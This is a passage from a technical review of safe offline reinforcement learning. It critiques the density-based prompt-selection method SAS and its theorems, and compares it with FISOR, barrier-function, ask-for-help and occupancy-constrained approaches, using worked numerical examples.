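Five steps reduce this factor to 1/32 if each step of the prompt is half as likely under θ, but only to 0.59 if each is 10% less likely. A five-step prompt can therefore rule out very different behaviour, but it does little to separate similar policies, one of which may be slightly more careful. The argument that the transformer recovers exactly θ* requires an infinitely long prompt. The inference also favours whichever policy the prompt resembles, whether or not that policy is safe.

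### What the descent check rewards

The function in step 4 is supposed to play the role of a Lyapunov function, which never rises as a system moves towards safety. Han and colleagues define it as

G_SAS(s,a) = min_π max_t E(s_t, π(s_t)) − E(s,a).

The first term of G_SAS is the lowest worst-case energy that any policy can achieve. In the proof, it is calculated from the first set of rollouts, so it is a constant m throughout the episode. Therefore G_SAS = m − E(s,a), which falls exactly when the energy rises.

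As written, then, the check is reversed. A rollout with energies 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 passes at every step, while one with energies 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 fails at every step. The safe set is reversed too. Han and colleagues' poster defines it as the pairs with G_SAS ≤ 0, meaning those with an energy of at least m, but the method's other condition requires G_SAS to be above 0.

Recalculating the worst energy ahead from each pair would better fit the paper's map of G_SAS, which has high values in directions that lead to hazards, but it would not fix the check. In the trap on a line from the previous section, the agent moves right twice through familiar pairs and reaches a state where every action has an energy of 6.40. On this reading, G_SAS is 4.61, then 4.61, then 0, so every step into the trap passes the check.

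In an ablation, adding the second set of rollouts lowered the cost on all three tasks. The code may use a different sign from the formula, or a second round of prompting may help for some other reason.

One theorem rewrites the Lyapunov conditions as a likelihood that the transformer can maximise. The proof assigns each step a probability that depends only on whether the conditions hold at that step, so maximising the likelihood means maximising the number of steps that pass. A rollout that passes at 99 of 100 steps therefore scores almost as well as a perfect one. But the usual Lyapunov argument requires every step to pass, because a single failure can take the system out of the safe set.

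### A feasible region that contains the crash

The paper also tries to connect occupancy to cost. Let d be the limit on expected cost, C_max the highest cost of a single step, and D the concentrability coefficient. Han and colleagues define a feasible region as all pairs with

ρ̂^π(s,a) ≥ d / (C_max D),

and state that staying inside it satisfies the cost limit.

The three-state vehicle is a counterexample. Without the factor 1 − γ, which Han and colleagues omit, Crash has an occupancy of 1.29. With a cost limit of 0.5, a highest cost of 1 and D = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so Crash lies inside the feasible region. The only pair outside it is going forward from Edge. A larger D lowers the threshold, so it cannot exclude Crash. The vehicle's expected cost is 1.29, more than twice the limit.

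The threshold also moves in the wrong direction. A stricter cost limit or poorer data coverage lowers it, so more pairs count as feasible, and all of them do when the limit is zero.

Bounded costs do imply something weaker. In a safe policy, a pair with the highest possible cost cannot have occupancy above d/C_max, because that pair alone would then break the limit. Costly pairs must therefore have low occupancy, but it does not follow that pairs with high occupancy have low cost. The valid coverage inequality from earlier avoids this mistake by bounding the policy's cost with the average cost in the data, which the feasible region leaves out. The paper's appendix reaches its conclusion by assuming that every costly pair already has low occupancy.

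### The escape bound

The main theorem concerns the probability that the selected rollout leaves a low-energy region. For N rollouts in the first set, M in the second and T steps in each, the bound is

(average energy in the data / c₂)^(NT) + exp(−2Mκ²(c₂ − c₁)² / (T L²)).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the lower and upper energy limits of the region, L is the largest change in G_SAS in one step, and κ is a scaling constant.

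The first term starts from p, the probability that a step's energy is at least c₂, and raises it to the power NT. This is the probability that every step of every rollout is bad. But one bad step is enough to take a rollout out of the region, so selection fails whenever each of the N rollouts contains at least one. If steps are independent, as the proof assumes, the probability of failure is

(1 − (1 − p)^T)^N.

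For p = 0.05 and five rollouts, the two formulas give:

| Steps per rollout | Published formula, p^(NT) | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^-20 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 10^-65 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10^-650 | 0.97 |

Lengthening the rollouts lowers the published figure but raises the real risk. At 100 steps, it would take about 780 rollouts to bring the risk down to 1%.

Bad steps probably cluster, which would make failure less likely than the corrected formula suggests. No matter how they cluster, a rollout contains a bad step with probability at least p, so five independent rollouts all fail with probability at least p^5. That is about 3 in 10 million, still far more than 10^-65.

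In practice p is unknown, so the theorem replaces it with an upper limit from Markov's inequality, the average energy divided by the threshold c₂. With an average energy of 5 and a threshold of 8, this limit is 0.625. The corrected formula then gives an upper limit above 99.9% on the probability of failure over ten steps, so the guarantee is useless. Markov's inequality also requires that energies are never negative, but the vehicle's most common pair, staying on the road, has an occupancy of 7.19 in this convention and so an energy of about −2.

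The second term uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count exceeds its expected value by a given amount, but the proof leaves out the expected value. Suppose a rollout has ten steps, the descent check fails at half of them on average, and three or more failures make the rollout unacceptable. For five rollouts, the published term is 0.0001, but the probability that all five are unacceptable is 0.75.

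Even a correct version would apply only to an imagined rollout. The real episode follows different dynamics, and the agent may not repeat what is in its prompt.

### Results on the navigation tasks

The method may still work despite the flaws in its theory. Han and colleagues tested it mainly in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A point-shaped robot or a small car must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each combination of robot and goal has an easier and a harder version, for twelve tasks in total.

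*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) supplied the training data and defined the measure of safety, normalised cost. This is the total cost of an episode divided by a limit, and a value below 1 counts as safe. The published figures average over three limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in a related collection, Bullet-Safety-Gym (*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024)). The average can hide a violation. An agent with a cost of 34 per episode scores 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43 against the limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its average is 0.99, so the agent counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

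Han and colleagues also tried two other kinds of prompt. One was a random trajectory, and the other came from the rollout with the highest peak energy, the opposite of what SAS selects. Averages over the twelve tasks, calculated from their ablation table, are:

| Prompt for the plain Decision Transformer | Normalised reward | Normalised cost | Episodes with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 1.24 | 89% |
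| Random | 0.39 | 1.13 | 90% |
| Highest energy | 0.38 | 1.17 | 88% |
| SAS | 0.40 | 1.03 | 87% |

SAS has the lowest cost and the highest reward. But the random prompt provides 56% of the reduction in cost, and even the prompt chosen for high energy provides 37%. Having some history in the prompt apparently helps the transformer at the start of an episode, whatever the history's energy.

The choice of prompt seems to help. SAS had a lower cost than the random prompt on eleven of the twelve tasks, which would be unlikely if the energy score carried no information. Its advantage over the random prompt is modest, averaging 0.09. One task, the harder version of the point robot's goal task, accounts for a third of the total improvement over no prompt.

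The share of episodes with any cost, shown in the last column, barely changes. SAS reduces how much cost an episode accumulates, but the robot still incurs some in nearly nine out of ten episodes. Most of the small drop comes from the car's easier pushing task, where the share fell from 67% to 48%. An illustration in the paper shows the agent with SAS steering cleanly around hazards that the plain agent enters, but on that task the share fell only from 88% to 87%.

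Increasing the number of imagined rollouts from 5 to 100 made no significant difference either, and on one of the three tasks tested it raised the cost, although the theorem predicts a much smaller risk with 100 rollouts. Han and colleagues suggest that a large search favours pairs with extremely high occupancy at the expense of the task. This would be expected if very low energy were only a rough guide to good behaviour. Prompts of three, five and ten steps showed no clear ranking, while joining five segments into one prompt increased the cost.

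### Results with a cost-aware agent and other robots

The gain looks larger with the Constrained Decision Transformer. Average cost on the twelve tasks fell from 1.18 to 0.895, with almost the same reward, and the number of tasks with a cost below the limit of 1 rose from three to nine. Four of those nine were close to the limit, at 0.94 to 0.98.

This comparison is less controlled than the previous one. All twelve costs for the version without SAS are identical to those in the 2023 benchmark paper, which suggests that Han and colleagues copied them instead of running that version alongside their own. They also added a state decoder to their network, so part of the difference could come from training. The ablation with random prompts covers only the plain Decision Transformer.

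On eight tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, SAS reduced the cost-aware agent's average cost from 1.04 to 0.37 but also halved its reward, from 0.68 to 0.34. The paper's abstract describes SAS as maintaining or improving return, which is not true here. A robot that moves less will often touch fewer hazards, so part of the lower cost may come from less progress on the task.

Han and colleagues also tested walking and hopping robots from D4RL, where failure means that an episode ends early, typically with a fall. These tests have no cost labels:

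| Robot and training data | Failure without SAS | Failure with SAS | Score without SAS | Score with SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 100% | 100% | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 54% | 46% | 82.2 | 89.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 100% | 60% | 43.9 | 69.1 |
| Humanoid, medium | 97% | 87% | 40.5 | 50.6 |
| Humanoid, expert | 20% | 10% | 98.5 | 103.5 |

The benefit is clearer here, especially for Walker2d with medium-replay data, which come from an agent still in training. A falling robot enters unusual positions, so the familiarity of a state is a more plausible guide to staying upright than to avoiding a hazard on the floor. But the table compares SAS only with using no prompt, and the navigation tasks show that a random prompt can achieve a lot.

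### Comparison with training for safety

If someone has cost labels and can train a new policy, SAS has a strong competitor in FISOR. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, built it to avoid violations altogether, where most methods only limit their expected total. Let h(s) be positive in states that violate a safety constraint and negative elsewhere. FISOR learns

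V(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t),

the worst violation that the best policy cannot avoid. This has the same form as the Lyapunov density model, with actual violations in place of energy. States with V(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, meaning that some policy can stay safe from there forever.

In feasible states, the policy then pursues reward using actions that keep it feasible, while in other states it ignores reward and acts to reduce the violation. Without this recovery mode, average cost on six car tasks rose from 0.53 to 4.09.

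FISOR learns V from recorded transitions with the backup

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}.

Zheng and colleagues estimate the lowest value among recorded actions with a regression that gives more weight to low values, so that they don't have to trust unrecorded actions. The benchmark only labels costs, so they set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. With their discount factor of 0.99, an unavoidable violation n steps ahead gives a value of −1 + 26 × 0.99^n, which stays positive for up to 324 steps. If the learned values are accurate, the warning therefore reaches much further ahead than an occupancy calculated over three steps.

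Han and colleagues compare FISOR with SAS, applied to the cost-aware agent, on 14 tasks. FISOR has the lower cost on 13. Six of the 14 rows are doubtful because they concern the point robot, which does not appear in Zheng and colleagues' main results, and five of them repeat that paper's figures for car tasks or its overall average. The other eight rows, from Bullet-Safety-Gym, match the paper. FISOR has the lower cost on all eight and the higher reward on five.

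The two papers also share six car tasks that the comparison omits. Their published results give a more mixed picture:

| Shared tasks | FISOR cost | SAS cost | FISOR reward | SAS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Six car tasks in Safety Gymnasium | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

On the car tasks, SAS earns more than twice the reward of FISOR at a higher cost. The table understates FISOR's advantage in safety because FISOR's cost limits are stricter, at 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and 10 for Safety Gymnasium. Under a limit of 10, FISOR's normalised cost of 0.53 is 5.3 per episode, while SAS's 0.87 would be about 17 under even the strictest limit in the SAS tests.

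The cost-aware transformer has difficulty staying within strict cost limits on its own. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, its cost on the six car tasks was between 2 and 13 times the limit of 10. It is unknown whether SAS could reduce costs that high to within the limit.

Han and colleagues call the methods complementary because FISOR produces a new policy and SAS adjusts an existing one. Combining them would take further work because FISOR's policy takes only the current state as input and cannot use a prompt. FISOR also has the coverage problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their safety values are reliable only if the data cover the states that the new policy visits.

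### Why density might have helped here

Han and colleagues attribute their results to the datasets. Experts avoid hazards, so their demonstrations concentrate in safe regions, and the regions where the data is dense mostly have low cost. On this account, the plain Decision Transformer needs no cost labels because the demonstrations already reflect the costs the experts were trained to avoid.

The way the datasets were built only partly supports this. The experts learned to limit costs, but the benchmark's creators trained them under a range of limits and then removed trajectories where many had similar rewards and costs. This makes the data more varied, but it weakens the link between how often a behavior appears in the data and how often a careful expert would choose it. The highest cost of a recorded trajectory is 100 on the easiest task and 400 on another, well above the limits of 20 to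 80.

A policy that imitates the whole dataset has an average cost of 1.06 on the twelve tasks, close to the 1.03 of SAS with the plain transformer, though its reward is much lower. (The SAS paper reports 1.85 for this policy because it lists 10.5 for one task where the benchmark paper has 1.05.) Imitating only the trajectories that satisfy the cost limit reduces the cost to 0.60. Knowing which trajectories were safe therefore lowers the cost far more than choosing prompts by density, but the reward is also lower.

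Han and colleagues state two limitations. The imagined rollouts take extra computation, and the score depends on data density instead of explicit costs, so any guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the task. SAS is also limited in handling the changes after deployment that motivate it, because it receives only the starting state from the real environment and generates every later state in its rollouts with the model it learned in training. If a robot's brakes have worn since then, the imagined rollouts will still show them working, and the energy score will not reflect the wear.

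## Does low density mean danger, and high density safety?

Density measures how familiar a state-action pair is, while harm depends on what happens there. The vehicle from the three-state example has a case of every combination, shown here with its energies:

| | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Staying on the road (0.33) | Being in Crash (2.04) |
| Rare | Returning from Edge (2.86) | Going forward from Edge (4.24) |

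The score is correct for staying on the road and going forward from Edge, but wrong for returning from Edge and for Crash. Any threshold that accepts returning from Edge also accepts Crash. A threshold of 2.7 accepts Crash and rejects both actions available on Edge.

The reason is that a pair's energy adds the rarity of the state to the rarity of the action:

E(s,a) = −log d^π(s) − log π(a | s).

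The energy of returning from Edge is 2.63 + 0.22. Almost all of it comes from being on Edge, and returning is the only way to leave.

Both kinds of error occur in robotics. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) trained an imitation policy on recorded driving around an obstacle. Only 49% of its simulated episodes were safe, because it reproduced unsafe behaviour that was common in the data.

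Situations missing from the training data do not always lead to failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples with different outcomes. A robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels could also succeed with a green one. In a folding task, starting with a crumpled towel next to a spatula usually led to failure. If every recorded run succeeded, failures will look unfamiliar, but some successful runs may look unfamiliar too.

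### How the end of an episode changes the ranking

Crash has a low energy because the vehicle stays there after the accident. If the episode ends at the crash, the log records Crash only once. Its occupancy then falls from 1.8 times that of Edge to 0.18 times, and its energy rises to 4.35 on the same scale. Crash goes from the second most familiar pair to the least familiar, although the vehicle drives as before.

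Both conventions can give the right expected cost. When γ = 0.9, a cost of 10 for a crash recorded once has the same discounted total as a cost of 1 at every step from the crash onward. But the density score ignores costs, so adjusting them doesn't undo the change in its ranking.

A longer horizon makes the problem worse if the episode continues after a crash. With γ = 0.99, Crash accounts for 64% of the occupancy and becomes the most familiar pair. A planner on Edge that minimises the total energy of its next three steps then crashes the vehicle. Going forward and remaining in Crash for two steps has a total energy of 5.04 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 5.93, while returning to the road and staying there for two steps has a total of 3.65 + 1.22 + 1.22 = 6.10. A planner that minimised the highest single-step energy would return to the road.

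### The circularity of scoring a policy by its own occupancy

Han and colleagues describe their method as keeping the agent in regions that the offline data support, but they calculate energy from the policy's own occupancy in imagined rollouts. The regions where that occupancy is high match the regions the data support only if the policy behaves like the data. A policy's own occupancy is high wherever it often goes, even if those states are unsafe.

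The average energy of a policy under its own occupancy is

Σ d^π(s,a) [−log d^π(s,a)] = H(d^π),

which is the entropy of the occupancy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its time. Consider a reckless vehicle that always drifts off the road and always goes forward from Edge. With γ = 0.9, it spends 10% of its time on Road, 9% on Edge and 81% in Crash. Its average energy is 0.62, compared with 0.93 for the original vehicle. Judged by its own occupancy, the reckless vehicle is safer.

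Scoring the policy against a separate reference distribution d^ref adds a term:

Σ d^π(s,a) [−log d^ref(s,a)] = H(d^π) + KL(d^π ‖ d^ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy spends more time where the reference rarely goes. If the original vehicle is the reference, the reckless one has an average energy of 0.62 + 1.67 = 2.29. Scoring a policy against itself leaves out the divergence, which is the only part of the score that can reveal a departure from trusted behaviour.

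The reference policy must also be trustworthy. The original vehicle spends 13% of its time in Crash, so Crash still has a fairly high density. A reference policy that always returns from Edge gives Crash zero density and therefore infinite energy.

Seeking familiar states can still produce useful behaviour without a reference. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewarded an agent with the log density of its current state, under a model fitted to the states it had seen in the episode. With this reward, an agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

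In these environments, a careless agent keeps meeting new situations, so keeping things familiar takes skill. In a static environment, such as that of a crashed vehicle, the agent may get the same reward by doing very little. Berseth and colleagues expected poor results on most Atari games for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (2020) also reports poor performance when this kind of reward outweighed the task reward.

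When Berseth and colleagues started the density model with eight recorded walking runs, the humanoid learned faster and fell less often. These demonstrations served as a partial reference, though the agent's own states were then added to the model as well.

### Exploration rewards the same rarity

An agent that keeps visiting the same states learns little about its environment, so exploration methods often reward rare states. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the rewards for seeking and avoiding surprise use the same state density with opposite signs. In the cliff task, agents rewarded for novelty learned to jump off the cliff.

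One standard formulation of exploration maximises the entropy of the occupancy measure. By the formula above, this maximises the policy's average energy. A little more time in a pair changes the entropy at a rate of

−log d^π(s,a) − 1 = E(s,a) − 1,

so the learning algorithm in effect pays the agent the energy that a safety penalty would subtract.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, combine the two aims by maximising entropy under a limit. When the limit is on expected cost, their method subtracts β times the square of any excess. This reduces each pair's reward by 2β × excess × cost, so with β = 100 and an excess of 0.1, a pair with a cost of 1 loses 20. Rewards are not reduced while the policy satisfies the limit.

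For finite problems, the final policy provably comes close to the highest achievable entropy and exceeds the limit by at most a small amount. Earlier guarantees covered only averages over training, where caution at some stages can offset large violations at others. The new guarantee still allows violations during training.

The limit can also be on the KL divergence from a trusted policy's occupancy. The agent then looks for state-action pairs that are rare in its own behaviour but not too rare in the trusted policy's. For example, a car could explore a side street that it rarely uses but a careful driver often does. Exploration and safety conflict most directly when both are defined by rarity under the same distribution.

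*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) tested entropy maximisation with a cost limit on five simulated tasks. An explorer without the limit covered the state space well, including the dangerous parts. The constrained explorer met the limit and still explored the safe parts widely.

They then used the learned policies to guide agents on two new tasks, reaching a goal and pressing a button. Agents guided by the unrestricted explorer quickly earned high rewards but were not clearly safer than agents learning from scratch. Agents with a very cautious guide stayed safe but earned less than agents without a guide. The method with a cost limit gave both high rewards and safe training, but it needs a signal that identifies unsafe events, which density does not provide.

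### Collecting data only from safe behaviour

One way to prevent harmful actions from being common is to keep them out of the data. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) assume a behaviour policy whose trajectories stay inside a safe set. The policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn a better one. They build this policy from an existing controller or fit it to a dataset without unsafe states.

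If actions are discrete and the new policy takes only actions that the behaviour policy takes with positive probability, then the behaviour policy could have produced any trajectory that the new policy produces. Under the assumption, the new policy therefore also stays in the safe set, however small those probabilities are.

But data without failures contain no signal that separates safe actions from dangerous ones, so extrapolation error remains a problem. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise the KL divergence from the behaviour policy β. The target for Q-learning becomes

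r + γλ log Σ_{a′} β̃(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′,a′)/λ),

where β̃ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to β̃(a | s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

This is much weaker than the argument about trajectories requires. Suppose a familiar action has a probability of 0.99 under β̃ and a value of 5, while an unseen action has a probability of 0.01 and an overestimated value of 10. The new policy takes the unseen action 3% of the time with λ = 5 and 60% of the time with λ = 1.

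The experiments used two simple problems. On FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes to avoid, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning with the same behaviour policy. On CartPole, it reached high returns in four of six settings, and the pole generally tilted no further than under other methods with similar returns. In the other two settings, where the method had to estimate the behaviour policy from data and actions were continuous, it was too cautious and performed poorly.

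Someone also has to show that the behaviour policy is safe. Even after 300 independent runs without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 1% per run.

### Adding failure labels

If people can specify which states count as failures, the learner doesn't have to infer harm from rarity. Kang and colleagues added some of this information when they relabelled the points where runs had ended in falls or crashes. Tayal and colleagues make it central. They define a function ℓ(s) that is negative in failure states and learn a barrier function B from

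B(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a B(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. B is negative if failure is unavoidable, however common the state is in the data.

Like FISOR, the method makes this worst-case calculation using only recorded actions, but it reverses the sign, so its regression gives more weight to high values. A filter then uses B and a learned dynamics model to correct proposed actions.

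They compared several controllers on the obstacle task over 500 episodes and five random seeds:

| Controller | Safe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| Imitation with in-distribution barrier | 92.9% | 48.2 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |

The density-based in-distribution barrier already prevented most unsafe episodes. V-OCBF reduced the remaining share from 7.1% to 1.7%, and its higher reward suggests that it did so without blocking more useful actions.

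Labels don't solve the problem of sparse data. When Tayal and colleagues used learned dynamics to train the barrier as well, the share of safe episodes fell to 94.6%. They attribute the drop to the model's predictions for actions outside the dataset.

Giving more weight to good outcomes can also hide risk when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a car brakes on ice, and half the recorded attempts lead to a state with B = 1 and half to one with B = −1. If the regression gives high outcomes nine times the weight of low ones, its estimate is 0.8. That estimate would be reasonable if the driver could choose the better outcome, but here the car has an even chance of crashing. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that the learned barrier is not a verified guarantee. The barrier also covers only the kinds of failure that someone specified.

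### Treating the flag as a request for help

A flag can also mean that evidence is missing, in which case the action may or may not be dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent chooses an action, then finds the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If this state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor again and follows the answer.

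This avoids the circularity problem because only the mentor's answers make an action familiar. The agent's own repetitions never count.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called local generalisation: using the mentor's action from one state in another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the states, for some constant L. The agent must also be able to measure this distance. Plaut and colleagues note that without local generalisation, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding catastrophe, even with a mentor. With local generalisation and some standard assumptions about learning, the agent's total risk approaches the mentor's over long runs, even if the mentor is careless.

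The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, but it can still be very large. Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps on which the agent asks is at most T^(−1/(2n+2)) for T steps and n state variables. Over a million steps, this bound is 3% with one variable and 53% with ten. With ten variables, the bound falls to 10% only after 10^22 steps.

Practical methods for deciding when to ask an expert for help are also unreliable. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods, including detectors of unfamiliar situations, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test environment, access the other methods lacked.

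Another option is to require a second warning sign. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a novelty detector originally used as an exploration bonus. A network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations, so a large error indicates that an observation is unfamiliar. The system raises an alarm only if observations remain unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions remain uncertain.

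The method detected failures earlier and more accurately than the other methods tested, across five environments. Requiring both an unfamiliar situation and an uncertain robot avoids many false alarms, but a robot that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar situation may not trigger an alarm.

### When is low density a sound warning?

Suppose a trusted reference spends at most a share δ of its time in harmful pairs. As with the cost limit in SAS, no single harmful pair can then take up more than δ, so any pair that does is harmless. For the original vehicle, Crash alone takes up 0.129, so δ must be at least that large, and only staying on the road exceeds it. If a reference divides its time evenly among 10,000 pairs, each takes up 0.0001, and this test can't show that any of them is harmless unless δ is below 0.0001.

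Pairs below δ may be safe or harmful. Treating them as a reason for caution makes sense under these assumptions:

- There is evidence that the reference behaviour is safe, apart from how common it is.
- Time spent in a failed state does not make that state look familiar.
- The environment still responds to actions as it did when the data were collected.
- Pairs that the density estimator treats as similar have similar consequences.
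- The warning comes early enough for a safe response, and the controller has one.

The last assumption fails for the vehicle on Edge with a threshold of 2.7. That threshold flags both of its actions, so a controller that refuses flagged actions has none left to take. It needs a mentor or a fallback already shown to be safe, and here the right fallback is one of the two rejected actions.

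## What can occupancy measures do when the unsafe states are known?

If someone can list the unsafe states in advance, the occupancy measure gives a direct test of safety, which a policy passes if it spends little time in them. High occupancy of the unsafe set is then a warning, whereas the energy score flags rarely visited states. In the three-state example, the unsafe set is Crash, where the vehicle spends 12.9% of its time, and the criterion would limit that share.

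### The best policy under a limit

Expected reward and time in the unsafe set U are both sums over the occupancy d, so a constrained Markov decision process becomes a linear programme:

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the Bellman flow equation for every state, d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and a total occupancy of U of at most δ.

Without the flow equations, the solver could assign all the time to the state-action pair with the highest reward, even if no policy could reach it. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the optimal d for that pair divided by the total time in that state.

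Suppose a vehicle can drive slowly, for a reward of 1 per step and no risk, or fast, for a reward of 3 and a 10% chance of crashing at each step. Crash is absorbing and has no reward. Let x and y be the time spent driving slowly and fast, and z the time in Crash. With γ = 0.9, the flow equations reduce to

x + 1.9y = 1 and z = 0.9y,

so the reward, x + 3y, equals 1 + 1.1y. Without a limit, the vehicle always drives fast, earns 1.58 and spends 47% of its time in Crash. With a limit of 0.09 on z, the solution is y = 0.1 and x = 0.81. The reward falls to 1.11, and the vehicle drives fast on 11% of its steps.

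Every linear programme has a dual, which attaches a price to each constraint. Here each flow constraint has a price V(s), and the safety limit has a price λ ≥ 0:

minimise (1 − γ) Σ p₀(s) V(s) + λδ

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) for every pair,

where c is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere. V is an ordinary value function for a reward that loses λ at each step in U. In the example, λ is 1.22, so raising the limit by 0.01 would raise the reward by 0.012. At this price, both actions on the road have a value of exactly 10.

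Because of this tie, no fixed penalty makes the 11% mixture the only optimal policy. At any lower penalty the best policy always drives fast, and at any higher penalty it always drives slowly. An algorithm that alternates between optimising the policy and adjusting the penalty can jump back and forth between these two policies. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, proved that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value if some policy strictly satisfies the limits. Even then, a policy that is optimal at the right penalty can be unsafe, as always driving fast is here.

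*Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation* (2025) solves the linear programme with a stochastic algorithm that updates the occupancies and Lagrange multipliers together. It reports that the algorithm achieved near-optimal returns, consistently stayed within the limits and was less sensitive to its settings than standard methods.

### From time in the set to the chance of entering it

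The limit applies to an average over time and over runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash often. Under a limit of 9%, the constrained vehicle has a 1.1% chance of crashing at each step, so about two thirds of its 100-step drives include a crash. A limit of 5% permits a policy that never enters U in 19 runs out of 20 and spends all of the twentieth there. Brief accidents add little to the occupancy. With γ = 0.99, one step in U at time 100 adds 0.0037, so a limit of 0.5% permits a policy that hits a pedestrian at that step in every run.

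An occupancy limit does imply a bound on the chance of entering U by step T:

Pr(enter U by step T) ≤ Σ_{t≤T} Pr(s_t in U) ≤ d(U) / ((1 − γ)γ^T).

The first inequality comes from adding up the chances for the separate steps. The second holds because each of those steps has weight at least (1 − γ)γ^T in the occupancy. Paternain and colleagues use the same argument to choose the limit. With γ = 0.99, keeping the chance below 1% requires the occupancy of U to stay below 0.000037 for 100 steps and below about 0.000000004 for 1,000, which is far too small to verify by running the policy.

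The bound is tighter if U is absorbing. An agent that enters U by step T is then in U from step T onward, and those steps have a total weight of γ^T, so the probability of entering by step T is at most d(U)/γ^T. For the constrained vehicle over ten steps, this bound is 0.26, while the general bound is 2.6, which is useless because it exceeds 1. The true probability is 0.10.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) contains an exact version. If only the first entry into U has a cost, the expected discounted cost equals the chance of entering U before a random stopping time, where each step is the last with probability 1 − γ. The vehicle's 9% is therefore its chance of crashing on a drive that lasts ten steps on average. For drives that average 1,000 steps, one can treat U as absorbing and set γ to 0.999.

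For episodes of fixed length, discounting is unnecessary. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the chance of having any is also at most δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the converse is false. A policy that enters U in one episode out of 200 and stays there for 100 steps has a 0.5% chance of entry but an expected 0.5 unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 on expected unsafe steps would reject this policy, even though its chance of entry is below 1%.

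Discounting weakens the safety guarantee that an occupancy limit provides. Over 500 steps with γ = 0.99, a limit meant to keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state to at most 1% guarantees only that it is at most 30%, unless the designer tightens the limit.

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl under limits on its posture, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse, so they limited the cumulative cost. Their method produced far fewer violations than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and the policies also worked on the real robots. On the squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen penalty weight did about as well, but the right weight depends heavily on the task. The experiments used fewer runs per update than the safety theorem requires.

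### Density-constrained reinforcement learning

A single cost limit cannot prevent a policy from concentrating all its permitted time in one state. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead set limits for every state:

ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ^π(s) ≤ ρ_max(s),

where ρ^π(s) is the discounted number of visits to s. An upper limit of zero forbids a state, and a positive one can represent the capacity of a charging station.

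Ordinary cost limits have been described as a special case of density limits, but separate limits for each state cannot reproduce a limit on a sum. Limits of 0.05 on each of two states rule out a density of 0.08 in one and zero in the other, which a joint limit of 0.10 would allow. Each density limit is, however, a cost limit for one state, though a problem with continuous states would need infinitely many of them.

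The dual again turns limits into prices. The reward becomes

r(s,a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s),

where σ₊ is the price of exceeding the upper limit and σ₋ is a bonus for visiting states below their lower limit. Standard reinforcement learning can maximise this reward, so the algorithm needs no knowledge of the dynamics. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the adjusted reward.
2. Run the policy and estimate its density, with counts for discrete states or kernels for continuous ones.
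3. Update the prices: σ₊ ← max(0, σ₊ + α(ρ^π − ρ_max)), and likewise for σ₋ with ρ_min − ρ^π.

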